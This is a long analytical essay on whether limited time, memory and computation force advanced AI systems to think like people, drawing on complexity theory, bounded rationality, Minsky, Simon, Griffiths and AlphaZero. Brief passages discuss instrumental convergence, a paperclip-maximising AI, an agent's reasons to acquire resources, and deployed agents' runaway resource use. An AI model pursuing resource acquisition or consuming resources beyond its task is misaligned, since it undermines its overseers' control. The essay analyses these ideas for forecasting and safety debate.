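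Ganguly goes further and argues that no agent can in general compute its own prediction limit, the longest time over which its predictions stay within the tolerated error from every possible starting point. Ganguly's agent has a reasoning system, a predictor, and an internal model that partly describes both. According to Ganguly, the reasoning system could find the limit only by checking the predictor over unlimited stretches of time, which would amount to solving the halting problem. The agent would also be reasoning about itself, and Gödel proved that a consistent system able to do arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

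Ganguly only sketches the proof, and the sketch has a gap. If errors always grow as fast as the formula requires, then the formula gives a time by which the predictions have failed, and the agent never has to check beyond it. The difficulty would have to have another source, such as not knowing $\lambda$.

Probably no agent can compute its own prediction limit in every possible environment. A world could contain a chaotic flicker that stays too small to matter unless a certain computer program halts, which would make it large. The agent's predictions would stay good forever if the program ran forever, and eventually fail if it halted. An agent that could always compute its prediction limit could then always tell whether a program halts, which is impossible. But a real agent only needs to know its limit in the world it lives in. Weather forecasters estimate theirs by comparing old forecasts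 with the weather that followed.

### Questions that no procedure can answer

The halting problem is one of the two examples that Genewein and colleagues give under logic. No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on itself, then runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever. The checker would be wrong about this program either way. The other example is Gödel's incompleteness theorem. If a set of axioms is consistent, covers basic arithmetic and can be listed by a computer, some statements can be neither proved nor refuted from those axioms.

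These results hold for every computer, however fast. But they rule out a method that works in all cases, which an agent rarely needs. An AI checking that its control software won't freeze needs an answer for that software alone, and it can write the software in a style that makes the answer easy to find.

### Hard problems and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many problems have a method that always works but may take far too long. Complexity theorists usually measure the worst case, the time a method needs on the hardest input of a given size. In 3-SAT, for instance, the input is a list of conditions on $n$ yes-or-no choices. Each condition specifies an answer for three of the choices and requires at least one of them to match. The task is to find out whether any combination of choices meets every condition. With 100 choices there are $2^{100}$ combinations, and each additional choice doubles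 the number.

3-SAT belongs to NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly in the same sense. Most experts believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. A fast method for 3-SAT would yield fast methods for every problem in NP.

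The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It states that for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs time $2^{cn}$ in the worst case. The strong version, SETH, states that as the conditions get longer, no algorithm can do substantially better than trying all $2^n$ combinations of values.

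AI systems refuted both in October 2026. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on a blog that he shares with Bill Gasarch. OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT, and its versions with longer conditions, in time

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\; 2^{\,O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

where $m$ is the number of conditions. The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, so for any constant $c$ the algorithm eventually beats $2^{cn}$. An internal Claude model found another such algorithm. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model found the core of it on 16 October without human input, in the course of writing 14 million tokens (word-sized pieces of text). Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

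"Eventually" here means at enormous input sizes. If the hidden constant in the exponent were 1, and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent would shrink to half of $n$ only when $n$ reached $2^{256}$. That is about $10^{77}$ choices, not far below common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own settings that the algorithm tries every combination on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ choices and conditions, which includes any input that could fit into a computer's memory.

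The refutation therefore leaves practical problems as hard as they were, but it weakens many theoretical arguments, because computer scientists had used ETH and SETH to show that other problems were hard. One example is finding a group of $k$ people in a network who all know one another. If ETH were true, no method could do much better in general than checking every group of $k$. Another is computing edit distance, the fewest changes that turn one string of letters into another. SETH implied that the standard method was close to the best possible. These conclusions may still be true, as Fortnow notes, but ETH and SETH no longer support them.

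Arguments that rest only on P differing from NP are as well supported as before. The new algorithm doesn't extend to all of NP, because translating another problem into 3-SAT usually adds many more yes-or-no choices. For example, it doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through $n$ places), where the best known guaranteed methods still take about $2^n$ steps.

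Undecidability results such as the halting problem don't depend on any unproved assumption. Some bounds on running time are also unconditional, and AI systems have recently added important ones. Gasarch reports in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that multiplying two $n$-by-$n$ matrices (tables of numbers) takes at least $n^{2.25}/2$ multiplications or divisions. For $n = 1{,}000$ that is about 2.8 million, while the schoolbook method uses a billion. Anthropic and OpenAI also both proved that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P differs from NP. But these bounds apply to methods built from arithmetic operations. Gasarch notes that no one has proved the matrix bound for Boolean circuits, which work on individual bits as real computers do.

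A superintelligence would have to obey the proved bounds, but the unproved ones are less reliable than they used to look. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow admitted that nobody could be fully confident of assumptions such as SETH, but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. Much of the evidence for such assumptions was that many able people had looked for a faster method and failed. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a passage from about two years earlier in which Gasarch gives this as a reason to believe a different conjecture, but adds that it isn't mathematical evidence. It is especially weak evidence about what an agent better at mathematics than all of those people could do.

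### The frame problem

An agent also has to decide what to think about, because it cannot examine every sequence of events that might matter before it acts. Heylighen calls this impossibility the "frame problem". A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces $30^{60}$ sequences, or about $4 \times 10^{88}$, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer written with a vocabulary of 10,000 words has $10^{2000}$ possible versions.

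Heylighen builds on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who argued in 1972 that achieving a goal usually means keeping many interacting variables within acceptable limits. An agent can't judge such variables separately, and the number of combinations soon exceeds what any physical computer could evaluate. Heylighen concludes that any realistic utility function, a rule that assigns a value to every possible outcome, is "physically uncomputable".

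Heylighen uses this against two of Bostrom's theses. One is the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. In Heylighen's view, an intelligent agent has to ignore nearly everything, and it uses its values to select what to notice. Animals notice food and danger because evolution gave them preferences about both. Language models absorb human values from text along with human knowledge, and this helps them find the relevant next step. If a developer forced such a model to care only about paperclips, it could no longer tell what is relevant and would face the full explosion of possibilities.

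The other target is instrumental convergence. Heylighen imagines an AI that sets out to remove every obstacle to making paperclips. No amount of intelligence would let it finish, because the list of obstacles is endless and includes hurricanes, termites, software bugs and nesting birds. The AI would also have to work out how its remedies interact, since replacing wood with metal to stop termites creates a risk of rust.

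Chess engines play far better than any human without examining $10^{88}$ sequences, so they are a clear counterexample to the argument's assumption that an agent with a single goal must search exhaustively. Genewein and colleagues note that giving a brute-force search more computing power fails in practically every realistic domain, including chess. The big gains came from searching more efficiently, for instance by learning to estimate how good a position is without playing it out.

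A utility function can also be simple even when the best action is impossible to find. In chess, the rule that checkmate wins takes one line to write down, and anyone can apply it to a finished game. Counting paperclips is no harder in principle. Ashby's point is a strong objection to writing down everything that humans care about, and to finding a perfect plan for any complex goal, but it doesn't rule out an agent that has a simple goal and pursues it well.

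Heylighen describes several ways around the combinatorial explosion. Traditional programs use rules of thumb, and language models go straight to a few plausible next steps. But Heylighen argues that rules of thumb tend to work for only one type of problem, and that any general method needs some way of judging whether a step leads in the right direction.

The frame problem shows that an intelligent agent must have some way of picking out what matters, but it leaves open what the agent ultimately wants. The judgement doesn't have to come from human values. AlphaZero learned which positions are promising from the single goal of winning. Knowledge that comes from people can also serve other goals. An embezzler and an auditor look at the same entries in a company's accounts, largely for the same reasons, but want different things.

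The case against instrumental convergence has a similar weakness. An agent can benefit from removing its largest obstacles without removing every one. Companies keep cash in reserve and buy insurance without listing everything that could go wrong. Money and spare capacity are useful because they help with problems nobody foresaw, so an agent that can't list its obstacles has more reason to acquire these resources.

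Heylighen's argument does succeed against the idea of an unlimited optimiser. An AI that tried to weigh every consequence would never act, so any real AI must rely on learned shortcuts that sometimes fail.

### How long a test takes

Some knowledge comes only from experiments, and this is where the entry on real time matters. Genewein and colleagues give weather, living organisms, economies and societies as examples of systems that may be too complex to simulate accurately. If a discovery needs a chain of $L$ tests, each of which depends on the result of the one before and takes time $\tau$, then the discovery takes at least

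$$T \ge L\,\tau$$

however quickly the agent thinks between tests.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) illustrates this bound with a simulation. An agent works through hypotheses, some of which it can test only after confirming others. Each test takes 1 unit of time in the digital version and 100 in the physical version. An agent that always picked the most useful hypothesis available needed 9.4 units to finish the digital version and 902 to finish the physical one, or about nine tests in each. Luuk assumed from the start that intelligence has no effect on the length of a test, so the simulation isn't independent evidence for the bound. It does show that an agent that already wastes no tests can't save more time by being smarter.

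How much this matters depends on the size of $L$ and $\tau$. Luuk's example is drug development, where making a compound takes days to weeks, toxicity tests take weeks to months, and clinical trials take years. Luuk accepts that a more capable agent could run many tests in parallel, though this doesn't help when one test depends on the result of another. The agent could also design one experiment to answer several questions, or find the answer in data others have already collected. Each of these reduces $L$ without breaking the bound.

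Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it only in 2012. Luuk cites this delay in reply to the suggestion that a superintelligence could simply reason its way to new knowledge. But much of the delay came from the need for a powerful enough accelerator, and a more capable agent might have designed and built one sooner. The 48-year gap is therefore weak evidence of how quickly the particle could have been detected.

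The limit is weakest where tests are fast. Software can be tested at the speed of the computer, and proofs need no experiments, which helps explain how an AI could produce a major theorem with no human input.

### How far away the limits are

The main reply to these arguments is that real limits may still leave a lot of room above human performance. Genewein and colleagues make part of this point themselves, writing that limits from complexity theory are often worst cases and that approximate solutions often do well with far less computation than the worst case would require.

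In 2006, David Applegate and colleagues solved a travelling salesman problem from chip design, finding a provably shortest route through 85,900 points. A method that took $2^n$ steps for $n$ points would have needed a number of steps almost 26,000 digits long. The team succeeded because real collections of points have structure that an algorithm can use. Real 3-SAT problems have such structure too. Practical programs for 3-SAT record why a partial combination fails so they don't repeat the mistake. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat these programs. He also writes that, apart from breaking codes, he is running out of real-world tasks that would still need P to equal NP.

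But approximation has proved limits too. Suppose a city wants to post as few guards as possible at its junctions so that every street has a guard at one end or the other. One easy method picks any street without a guard, posts guards at both ends, and repeats until every street is covered. It never uses more than twice the minimum. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that an OpenAI system has proved the unique games conjecture. Together with earlier work, this means that if P differs from NP, no fast method can guarantee a fixed multiple of the minimum below two. This limit too concerns the worst case, and a method with no better guarantee may come very close to the minimum on the street plans of actual cities.

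Kaj Sotala, an AI safety researcher, gave a similar reply about prediction in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017). He looked at research on human experts, whose skill seems to depend on imagining how events might unfold and on recognising patterns. He concluded that prediction has real limits but that AI could still improve substantially on humans. Luke Muehlhauser argued more broadly in the essay *Plenty of Room Above Us* that human intelligence is nowhere near the highest possible level.

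Although incomplete, this reply is convincing because none of the six limitations holds an agent to the human level. Heylighen is right that extra reasoning brings diminishing returns where good data are scarce, but the returns may still be large at the point where humans stop.

Whether an agent with far more resources than a human would still have to ration them depends largely on its task. Some tasks have a fixed difficulty. Once a child has mastered noughts and crosses, the limits of the child's mind no longer affect the game, and the same might be true of a superintelligence designing a bridge. Other tasks get harder as agents improve. Traders have to outguess one another, so even if they all had better machines, each would still have to decide what to analyse and when to stop.

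## Do finite means force similar designs?

An agent that can't examine everything needs a way to limit what it examines. Premise 3 is that there are few workable ways to do this, so advanced agents will be organised much like the agents we already know.

The classic case that finite means force similar designs is Minsky's (1985) *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, which argued that people could talk to intelligent aliens willing to cooperate, because both sides would think in similar ways. Wherever the aliens evolved, they too would have had to solve problems with limited space, time and materials.

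### Economics and sparseness

Minsky gave two reasons for expecting the similarity. The first, which he called economics, is that an agent can keep track of space and materials if it divides the world into things, and can decide how to use its time if it has explicit goals. He therefore expected every intelligence to develop symbols for objects, causes and goals. He added that grouping features into objects lets an agent learn from experience, which would otherwise be hard because exact repeats are rare, as the camera example showed.

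The second reason was sparseness, the idea that some useful concepts have no close alternatives. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow set out to explore all possible Turing machines, starting with the smallest. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a list of rules. Of the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck in loops. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one symbol longer. Minsky concluded that any search that begins with simple processes will find ordinary counting long before it finds an alternative.

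We also can't change arithmetic only slightly. If we declare that 139 equals 145, subtracting 139 from both sides makes 0 equal to 6. Then 4 plus 5 equals 3, and a farmer who counted this way couldn't tell 9 sheep from 3.

This is good evidence that aliens who count would count as we do, but much weaker evidence about how their minds work. The smallest Turing machines are a tiny sample of all possible programs. By one common count, there are 20,736 machines with two states and two symbols, and almost 17 million with three states and two symbols. Minsky only suspected that objects, causes and goals are as isolated as arithmetic. Even if they are, agents can share a concept but little else, as an accountant and a pocket calculator share arithmetic.

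The sparseness argument also assumes a search that tries simple things first, as Minsky thought evolution must. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers in a large network. A survey of small Turing machines can't show whether this process also finds simple ideas first.

Minsky went on to list seven ingredients that he expected any intelligent alien to use:

- subgoals
- descriptions of things in terms of their parts and relations
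- symbols for causes
- memories of similar problems
- efficient use of scarce resources
- planning before filling in details
- enough self-awareness to look after its own welfare

He called his own arguments "very weak". He saw no way to prove that every intelligent problem-solver must replace hard problems with easier ones, although he knew of no other method as powerful. He also accepted that his arguments might apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution, when beings are still concerned with survival, communication and control of the physical world, but he hoped that more advanced beings would still keep account of time and space in a way we could recognise. The possible limit to early stages is a problem for premise 3, which is supposed to apply to the most advanced agents.

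### The best program for a given machine

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon developed the idea of bounded rationality, which describes how agents decide when they have limited time and ability to deliberate. Simon's agents often "satisfice", meaning they search only until they find an option that is good enough.

A more exact idea comes from Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They call a program bounded optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environment:

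$$l_{\text{opt}} = \underset{l \in \mathcal{L}_M}{\arg\max}\; V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Here $M$ is the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs it can run, and $\mathbf{E}$ is the set of environments it might face, each with a probability. $V$ is the average value of what happens when the machine runs program $l$. The definition accounts for time spent thinking. A chess program that searched every line to the end would eventually find the right move, but it might take $10^{50}$ times too long and lose on the clock.

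Russell and Subramanian illustrate the idea with a machine that reads addresses and sorts letters into bins. It jams if the next letter arrives before it has dealt with the last one. In a simplified case, a machine has three decision procedures. The quick one takes 2 seconds and gives answers worth 0.2 on average, the medium one takes 5 seconds and gives answers worth 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds and gives answers worth 0.7. When time runs out, the machine acts on the best answer it has.

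If the machine always has 10 seconds, it should run the slow procedure. If the deadline is instead equally likely to fall at any moment in those 10 seconds, the slow procedure alone has an average value of only 0.21, because it usually doesn't finish. Running the quick procedure and then the medium one is better, at 0.25. On a machine four times as fast, the slow procedure becomes the better choice again, at about 0.58, compared with 0.44 for the quick and medium procedures together. The best design for the same task therefore depends on both the deadline and the hardware.

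This supports the idea that limits shape an agent, but it doesn't show that they leave few designs possible. Russell and Subramanian consider a chess computer with only 8 megabytes of memory. The number of programs that could fit in it has about 20 million digits. At least one must be the best, but we can't tell from the definition how many others come close, or whether the good ones resemble each other. Russell and Subramanian expect the details of the best designs to be "rather arcane".

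They also speculate that a good design would stay good across a fairly wide range of machines, as long as the machine is neither very small nor powerful enough to compute perfect decisions. If so, improving an AI's hardware might leave its organisation roughly unchanged. That would support premise 3, but it gives no reason to think the organisation would be like a person's.

They also built a general program that runs procedures suited to longer and longer deadlines, doubling the deadline each time. On a machine four times as fast, it does at least as well as a program designed for one particular pattern of deadlines. This suggests that a designer with a fast enough machine can do without the best design, and that limited resources force a particular design only when the agent has little to spare or has to compete with others that waste less.

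Pei Wang (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has finite time and memory, must accept new tasks at any moment and respond in real time, and learns from experience. If a system already knows the best method and has the resources to run it, Wang regards the problem as ordinary computer science. He argues that better hardware won't end these shortages, because there will always be problems for which the system can't wait for more information or a new machine.

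On this definition, premise 2 is true of every intelligent agent, but premise 3 still doesn't follow. Wang thinks AI researchers should study the human mind's mechanisms because evolution adapted those mechanisms to similar purposes, but he adds that they are "not the only possibilities". He gives the example of a program that defines each concept by a strict rule, which works in a simple, unchanging domain but fails when something unexpected happens, while people have looser concepts and revise them. Any adaptable agent probably needs concepts it can revise, but they needn't be human concepts.

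### Planning in stages

Subgoals, the first item on Minsky's list, can greatly shorten a search. Suppose an agent has ten options at each step and needs a plan of twelve steps. There are $10^{12}$ possible sequences, and a machine that checked a million per second would need almost twelve days to try them all. If the agent first chooses two good intermediate positions, the plan divides into three stages of four steps. Each stage has $10^4$ sequences, so the machine has only 30,000 to check, which takes 0.03 seconds.

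This saving depends on knowing where to put the subgoals. If the agent had a thousand candidates for each of the two positions and planned afresh for every pair, it would have to check 30 billion sequences. That would reduce the search by a factor of about 33 instead of 33 million.

The agent also rules out any plan that doesn't pass through the chosen positions, so it may miss the best one. Worse, the method can fail completely when the stages affect one another. A traveller to a remote island might choose the cheapest bus to the port, which is sensible for that stage alone, but arrive an hour after the weekly ferry has left.

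An agent can also shorten the search without subgoals. If it has learned to narrow the ten options at each step to two good ones, it has only $2^{12}$, or 4,096, sequences to check. If it instead knows exactly where it wants to end up and can reverse its steps, it can search six steps forward from the start and six back from the end, which takes about two million sequences and enough memory to compare them.

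Faster hardware helps little with long plans. A machine that checks a billion sequences per second could work through the twelve-step plan in 17 minutes, but a 24-step plan would take it 32 million years. Every thousandfold increase in speed adds only three steps to the plan it can search in the same time. Splitting the 24-step plan into stages of four steps, and searching each stage separately, reduces the work to 60,000 checks. An advanced AI would therefore need some shortcut for long plans, but the arithmetic gives no reason to expect the human shortcut rather than another.

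### Interruptions and emotions

Some writers have argued that limited resources lead to features that seem even more human. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), Simon argued that emotions help a mind with limited attention survive. He assumed that the central nervous system does only a few things at a time, but it has to serve many needs in a world of unexpected threats and opportunities.

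Such a system needs a way to stop working on one goal so that it can pursue others. According to Simon, it might stop because it has reached the goal, the result is good enough, it has run out of time, or every method it tried has failed. Urgent needs can't wait until then, so part of the system has to keep watching for them while the rest works, and be able to interrupt the current task.

Simon argued that much of what people call emotion is this kind of interruption. A sudden loud noise gives a person a new goal, arouses the body and produces a feeling. The theory also explains why some emotions fade with practice. A beginner on a bicycle often has to break off a conversation to watch the road, but a skilled cyclist rarely does.

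Simon wrote that his subject was people, not computers. Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, applied a similar idea to machines. In their account, emotions arise when one motive disturbs the processes that other motives have started. This might happen, for example, when an agent perceives or imagines a threat to something it cares about. In 1990, someone on an online forum suggested that emotions might emerge from what a system needs to survive in the real world, and Sloman replied that he and Croucher had argued much the same.

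The argument shows that an agent with several goals and one body needs a way to interrupt what it is doing, but this is a modest resemblance to human minds. Ordinary computers have used interrupts for decades, and nobody thinks those interrupts involve fear. Simon separated the change of goal from the bodily arousal and the feeling, and his theory is mainly about the change of goal.

A machine might also need fewer interruptions than a person. An AI that can start another copy of itself could have the copy respond to a fire alarm while it continued its own work. It would still have to stop if both jobs needed the same robot arm. Simon also pointed out that parts working in parallel have to coordinate if they depend on one another, and he argued that the coordinating system would itself have to work in series.

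### Why people can't do two sums at once

People can walk and talk at the same time, but they can't solve a calculus problem while composing a shopping list. This is odd, given how much the brain does in parallel. Musslick and Cohen, in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control* (2021), attribute such limits to different tasks sharing representations, the internal patterns that stand for things like colours and shapes.

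An agent might have to respond to an object's colour or shape, sometimes by naming and sometimes by pointing. If it uses one representation of colour for both responses, practice at naming colours also helps it point to them, so it learns quickly. But if it tries to name the colour and point according to the shape at the same time, information about the colour also reaches the pointing response and interferes with it. Separate representations for each task avoid this problem but take longer to learn.

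Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*, asked which arrangement a rational agent would choose. Their agent earns one unit of reward for each task it gets right. With shared representations it has to do its tasks one after another, and waiting reduces the reward by $C$ for the second task, $2C$ for the third and so on. The two arrangements are equally good when $C$ equals

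$$C_{eq} = \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[\alpha]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(\alpha-1)]}\left(1-\frac{\sum_{t}\mu(t)\,f_T(t)}{\sum_{t}\mu(t)\,f_B(t)}\right)$$

In this formula, $\alpha$ is the number of tasks that arrive together, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. $f_B(t)$ and $f_T(t)$ are the chances of getting a task right after $t$ rounds of practice with shared and separate representations, respectively, and $\mu(t)$ is the weight the agent gives to a reward in round $t$. If the penalty for waiting is below $C_{eq}$, shared representations are better.

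In one of their settings, the agent has 1,000 rounds, and 70 percent of them contain only one task. It needs 200 rounds of practice to get half its answers right with shared representations and 400 with separate ones. If it mildly prefers early rewards, $C_{eq}$ is about 0.75, so it should share representations and work on one task at a time unless waiting would reduce the reward by about three quarters. Simulated agents that had to estimate these quantities also chose shared representations under a wide range of conditions.

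Sagiv and colleagues argue that this trade-off exists in any network, biological or artificial, and that the human limit comes from our short lives. Fast learning is very valuable to an agent that won't have long to use a method that is better but slower to learn. However, they assumed the shape of the learning curves rather than deriving it from how networks learn.

The same trade-off could easily lead people and machines to opposite choices. In their formula, $C_{eq}$ falls to 0.4 if the agent gives all rewards equal weight, and to about 0.03 if it also has 10,000 rounds instead of 1,000. Separate representations are then better in almost every case. Developers can train an AI once and use it for a very long time, or copy it to thousands of machines, so they have good reason to accept slower learning. They can also let the system share representations and run two copies when it has two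 tasks. However, sharing also helps a network apply what it has learned to new tasks, which might lead an AI to keep some of the human limit.

### Limits that machines need not share

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, the psychologist Thomas Griffiths (2020) argues that limits on time, computation and communication explain much of human intelligence. Machines need not have the same limits, so they need not develop the same solutions, and Griffiths expects artificial minds to differ from ours.

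People have limited time, so they have to learn from little data. Our ancestors had to recognise a tiger without seeing thousands of examples to survive, and a lifetime contains less than a million hours of experience. People therefore rely on strong built-in expectations about the world. Developers can often give a machine more data instead. The language model GPT-3 learned from more than 400 billion tokens of text, which would take a person over 5,000 years of non-stop talking to say.

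The limit on computation comes from having a single brain of fixed power. Griffiths argues that this limit is why people use subgoals, and that subgoals seem necessary to intelligence only because they are so common in human thinking. With enough computation, an agent could plan all the way to its final goal. He points to Go, where experts have found AI systems' play alien because they couldn't see what some moves were for. In his view, the systems choose such moves because the moves slightly improve the chance of winning much later, not because they achieve any particular subgoal.

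Griffiths's other example is the Rubik's cube. Mathematicians have shown that it can always be solved in 20 moves or fewer. He describes these short solutions as entries in a gigantic lookup table with little structure. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves. They memorise between a few dozen and a few hundred sequences of turns, and work through subgoals such as completing one side. The human method takes more moves, but it fits into a short booklet.

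People also can't copy the contents of one brain into another. Griffiths sees language, teaching, writing and institutions such as scientific journals partly as ways around this limit. Machines can pass what they have learned directly to other machines. If a robot uploaded its experience and was then eaten by a tiger, other robots could still use that experience.

In *Less is More*, Cohen, Hinaut and colleagues (2025) similarly propose that tight limits on energy and memory lead the brain to think in abstractions and break problems into parts. They describe AI, by contrast, as having virtually no such limits, which is an exaggeration because chips and electricity cost money. Genewein and colleagues discuss a related argument by the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who points out that people can think much faster than they can communicate, so they need rich models of the world and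 of one another to compensate. A machine with a fast connection might never develop comparable abstractions.

Griffiths's central point is that two finite agents can run short of different resources, and would then have no reason to economise in the same way. This is a serious problem for premise 3, but his two examples are weaker than they look.

A table with the best move for each of the Rubik's Cube's roughly 43 quintillion positions would fill about 27 million one-terabyte drives. Programs instead combine much smaller tables with search. One well-known program, by Herbert Kociemba, first brings the cube into a position that it can solve using only certain turns, and then solves it. That intermediate position is a subgoal, although it wouldn't look like progress to a person.

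Go programs can't plan to the end of the game either, so they rely on learned judgements of positions, like the chess programs discussed earlier. This saves computation without giving human observers any subgoals to recognise. It's a good counterexample to the idea that finite means force human-like planning, but it doesn't show what an agent with abundant computation would do.

### What digital systems gain

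Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, and each of them relaxes at least one of Griffiths's limits.

| Advantage | What it allows | Human limit it relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| Faster input and output | Reading several books within seconds | Time, communication |
| Faster processing | Thinking more quickly, or along many lines at once | Time, computation |
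| Larger working memory | Keeping far more material in use, and memorising large parts of the internet | Computation |
| Freedom from particular hardware | Moving to a better computer, perhaps while still running | Time, computation |
| Exact copying | Making backups, and starting new copies that have the same memories | Time, communication |
| Direct sharing of experience | Training one system on what another has done | Time, communication |

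According to Genewein and colleagues, these advantages grow as computers improve. A faster computer lets a person analyse more data, but it makes the AI itself faster.

The advantages have limits. Genewein and colleagues note that analogue computation, which brains use, could in principle need less energy than digital computation. They also point out that an agent can't always learn to make decisions by observing another agent's experience. A recording of a skilled driver, for instance, might not show which thing on the road made the driver brake.

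### The space of possible minds

A more general objection to premise 3 starts from the number of possible kinds of mind. Aaron Sloman wrote in 1984 about a "space of possible minds" containing human, animal and artificial ones. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that human minds take up a tiny part of this space. If a trillion bits are enough to specify a mind, there are about $2^{10^{12}}$ possible specifications, and a claim about all minds could fail for any one of them.

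This is a good reason to distrust claims that begin "every possible mind". But premise 3 is only about agents that work well with limited resources, and that group may be far smaller. Almost no possible arrangement of metal can fly, and the ones that can have a lot in common. Developers also have to be able to find a design. Nearly all programs would take longer than the age of the universe to find by chance, so they hardly matter to a forecast.

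Yet even a small share of an enormous space can contain a lot of variety. To survive winter food shortages, some animals store food, others migrate, and others hibernate. Each solution suits the animal's body and surroundings, so knowing that food is scarce isn't enough to predict which one a species will use. Similarly, we can expect a finite agent to ignore most details, limit its search and stop thinking at some point, without knowing how it will do any of these.

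### Where the limits return

Griffiths describes circumstances in which a machine would face all three human limits at once. It would have to work independently, in real time and on many kinds of task, as in his example of a space probe with little power and a slow connection to Earth. He expects such a machine to have characteristics similar to ours. An AI in a large data centre, with plenty of electricity and fast connections to its copies, is in a very different position.

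Today's AI agents nevertheless have to ration their resources. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes runaway resource use as a recurring failure of deployed agents. A conventional operating system can limit a program from outside, but it can't judge whether the program's goal justifies using more resources. Foster therefore argues that agents need budgets connected to their goals, as well as proper forms of memory. This is close to Simon's point that a mind needs some way to give up. It is modest evidence for premise 3, because engineers found the same need without trying to imitate people.

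*Memory limits* return when the task is large enough. A language model can take in only a certain amount of text at once, known as its context window, and Genewein and colleagues list very long contexts among the practical limitations of today's models. Still, a context window can hold several books, while human attention, according to Simon, covers about seven familiar items at a time. A person has to break even a long phone number into chunks. A model can read a whole contract at once, and needs notes, summaries and an index only for something like a company's entire archive. Its methods might then resemble a large office's record-keeping more than human memory.

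*Cost* has a similar effect. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task is falling by a factor of at least four per year. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and less than a thousand in ten. Many things an agent has to ration now would become almost free. But after ten years, the same money would buy about a million times as much computation, which adds only six steps to an exhaustive search in the earlier planning example. The agent could do today's tasks without economizing much, but it would still need shortcuts for longer plans.

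*Deadlines* depend on what else is happening. An AI that controls a chemical plant and thinks a thousand times faster than its operators may have more than enough time to consider every valve. It doesn't have that spare time when it competes with machines that are just as fast, as with the traders mentioned earlier. Genewein and colleagues expect competition to increase the demand for computing power in areas like cyber-defence, because cheaper AI gives both attackers and defenders a reason to use more of it.

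As machines improve, they will still have to ration their resources, but on larger problems and in contests with each other. An advanced AI could resemble people in having to choose what to think about, yet easily handle most of the things people have to choose between. This makes the resemblance less useful for forecasting, because human experience is a guide mainly to tasks that strain human minds.

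AI systems might also resemble people because of their training data. Most of today's leading models learn from large amounts of human writing, and Genewein and colleagues think this gives them human abstractions, at least to some degree. A model might divide a problem into familiar subgoals because limited resources forced it to, or because it has read many examples of people doing so. Evidence that a language model thinks like a person therefore can't by itself confirm premise 3. Systems that learned without human examples, such as AlphaZero, are a cleaner test.

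## Do AI systems show human-like limits?

An AI system can share a feature with human minds for at least three reasons. Doing the task well may require the feature. The system may have learned it from human data. Or the system and people may face the same constraint, such as a shortage of time or memory, and cope with it in the same way. Premise 3 depends on resemblances that come from shared constraints. A feature that the task requires supports premise 1 instead, and a feature learned from people supports neither premise.

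A chess program might castle early, as most people do, for several reasons. Castling early may be good chess, or the program may have imitated human games. Or perhaps neither the program nor a human player can calculate every attack, and moving the king to safety leaves both with less to calculate. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by training another program without human games and by giving the original program much more time or memory.

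| Explanation | If the system learns without human data | If the system gets far more time or memory |
|---|---|---|
| The task demands the feature | The resemblance remains | The resemblance remains |
| The system learned it from people | The resemblance disappears | The resemblance usually remains |
| Both face the same constraint | The resemblance remains | The resemblance weakens, at least on easier tasks |

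Few experiments make both changes. The explanations can also combine, because a shortage of time matters only when a task takes a lot of time.

### What AlphaZero learned without human games

AlphaZero guides its search with a neural network that estimates who is likely to win from a position and which moves deserve attention. The network started with random settings and learned only from games that AlphaZero played against itself. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examines whether the network nevertheless learned to represent the concepts that human players use.

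The researchers gathered concepts that a computer can calculate for any chess position, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Some came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and the researchers wrote 116 more themselves. They fed the network about 100,000 positions from recorded human games and tried to predict each concept from the network's internal activity. They allowed only simple formulas that used a small part of this activity, so that the formulas couldn't do the chess analysis. They repeated the test for each of the network's 20 layers and at many points during a million training steps.

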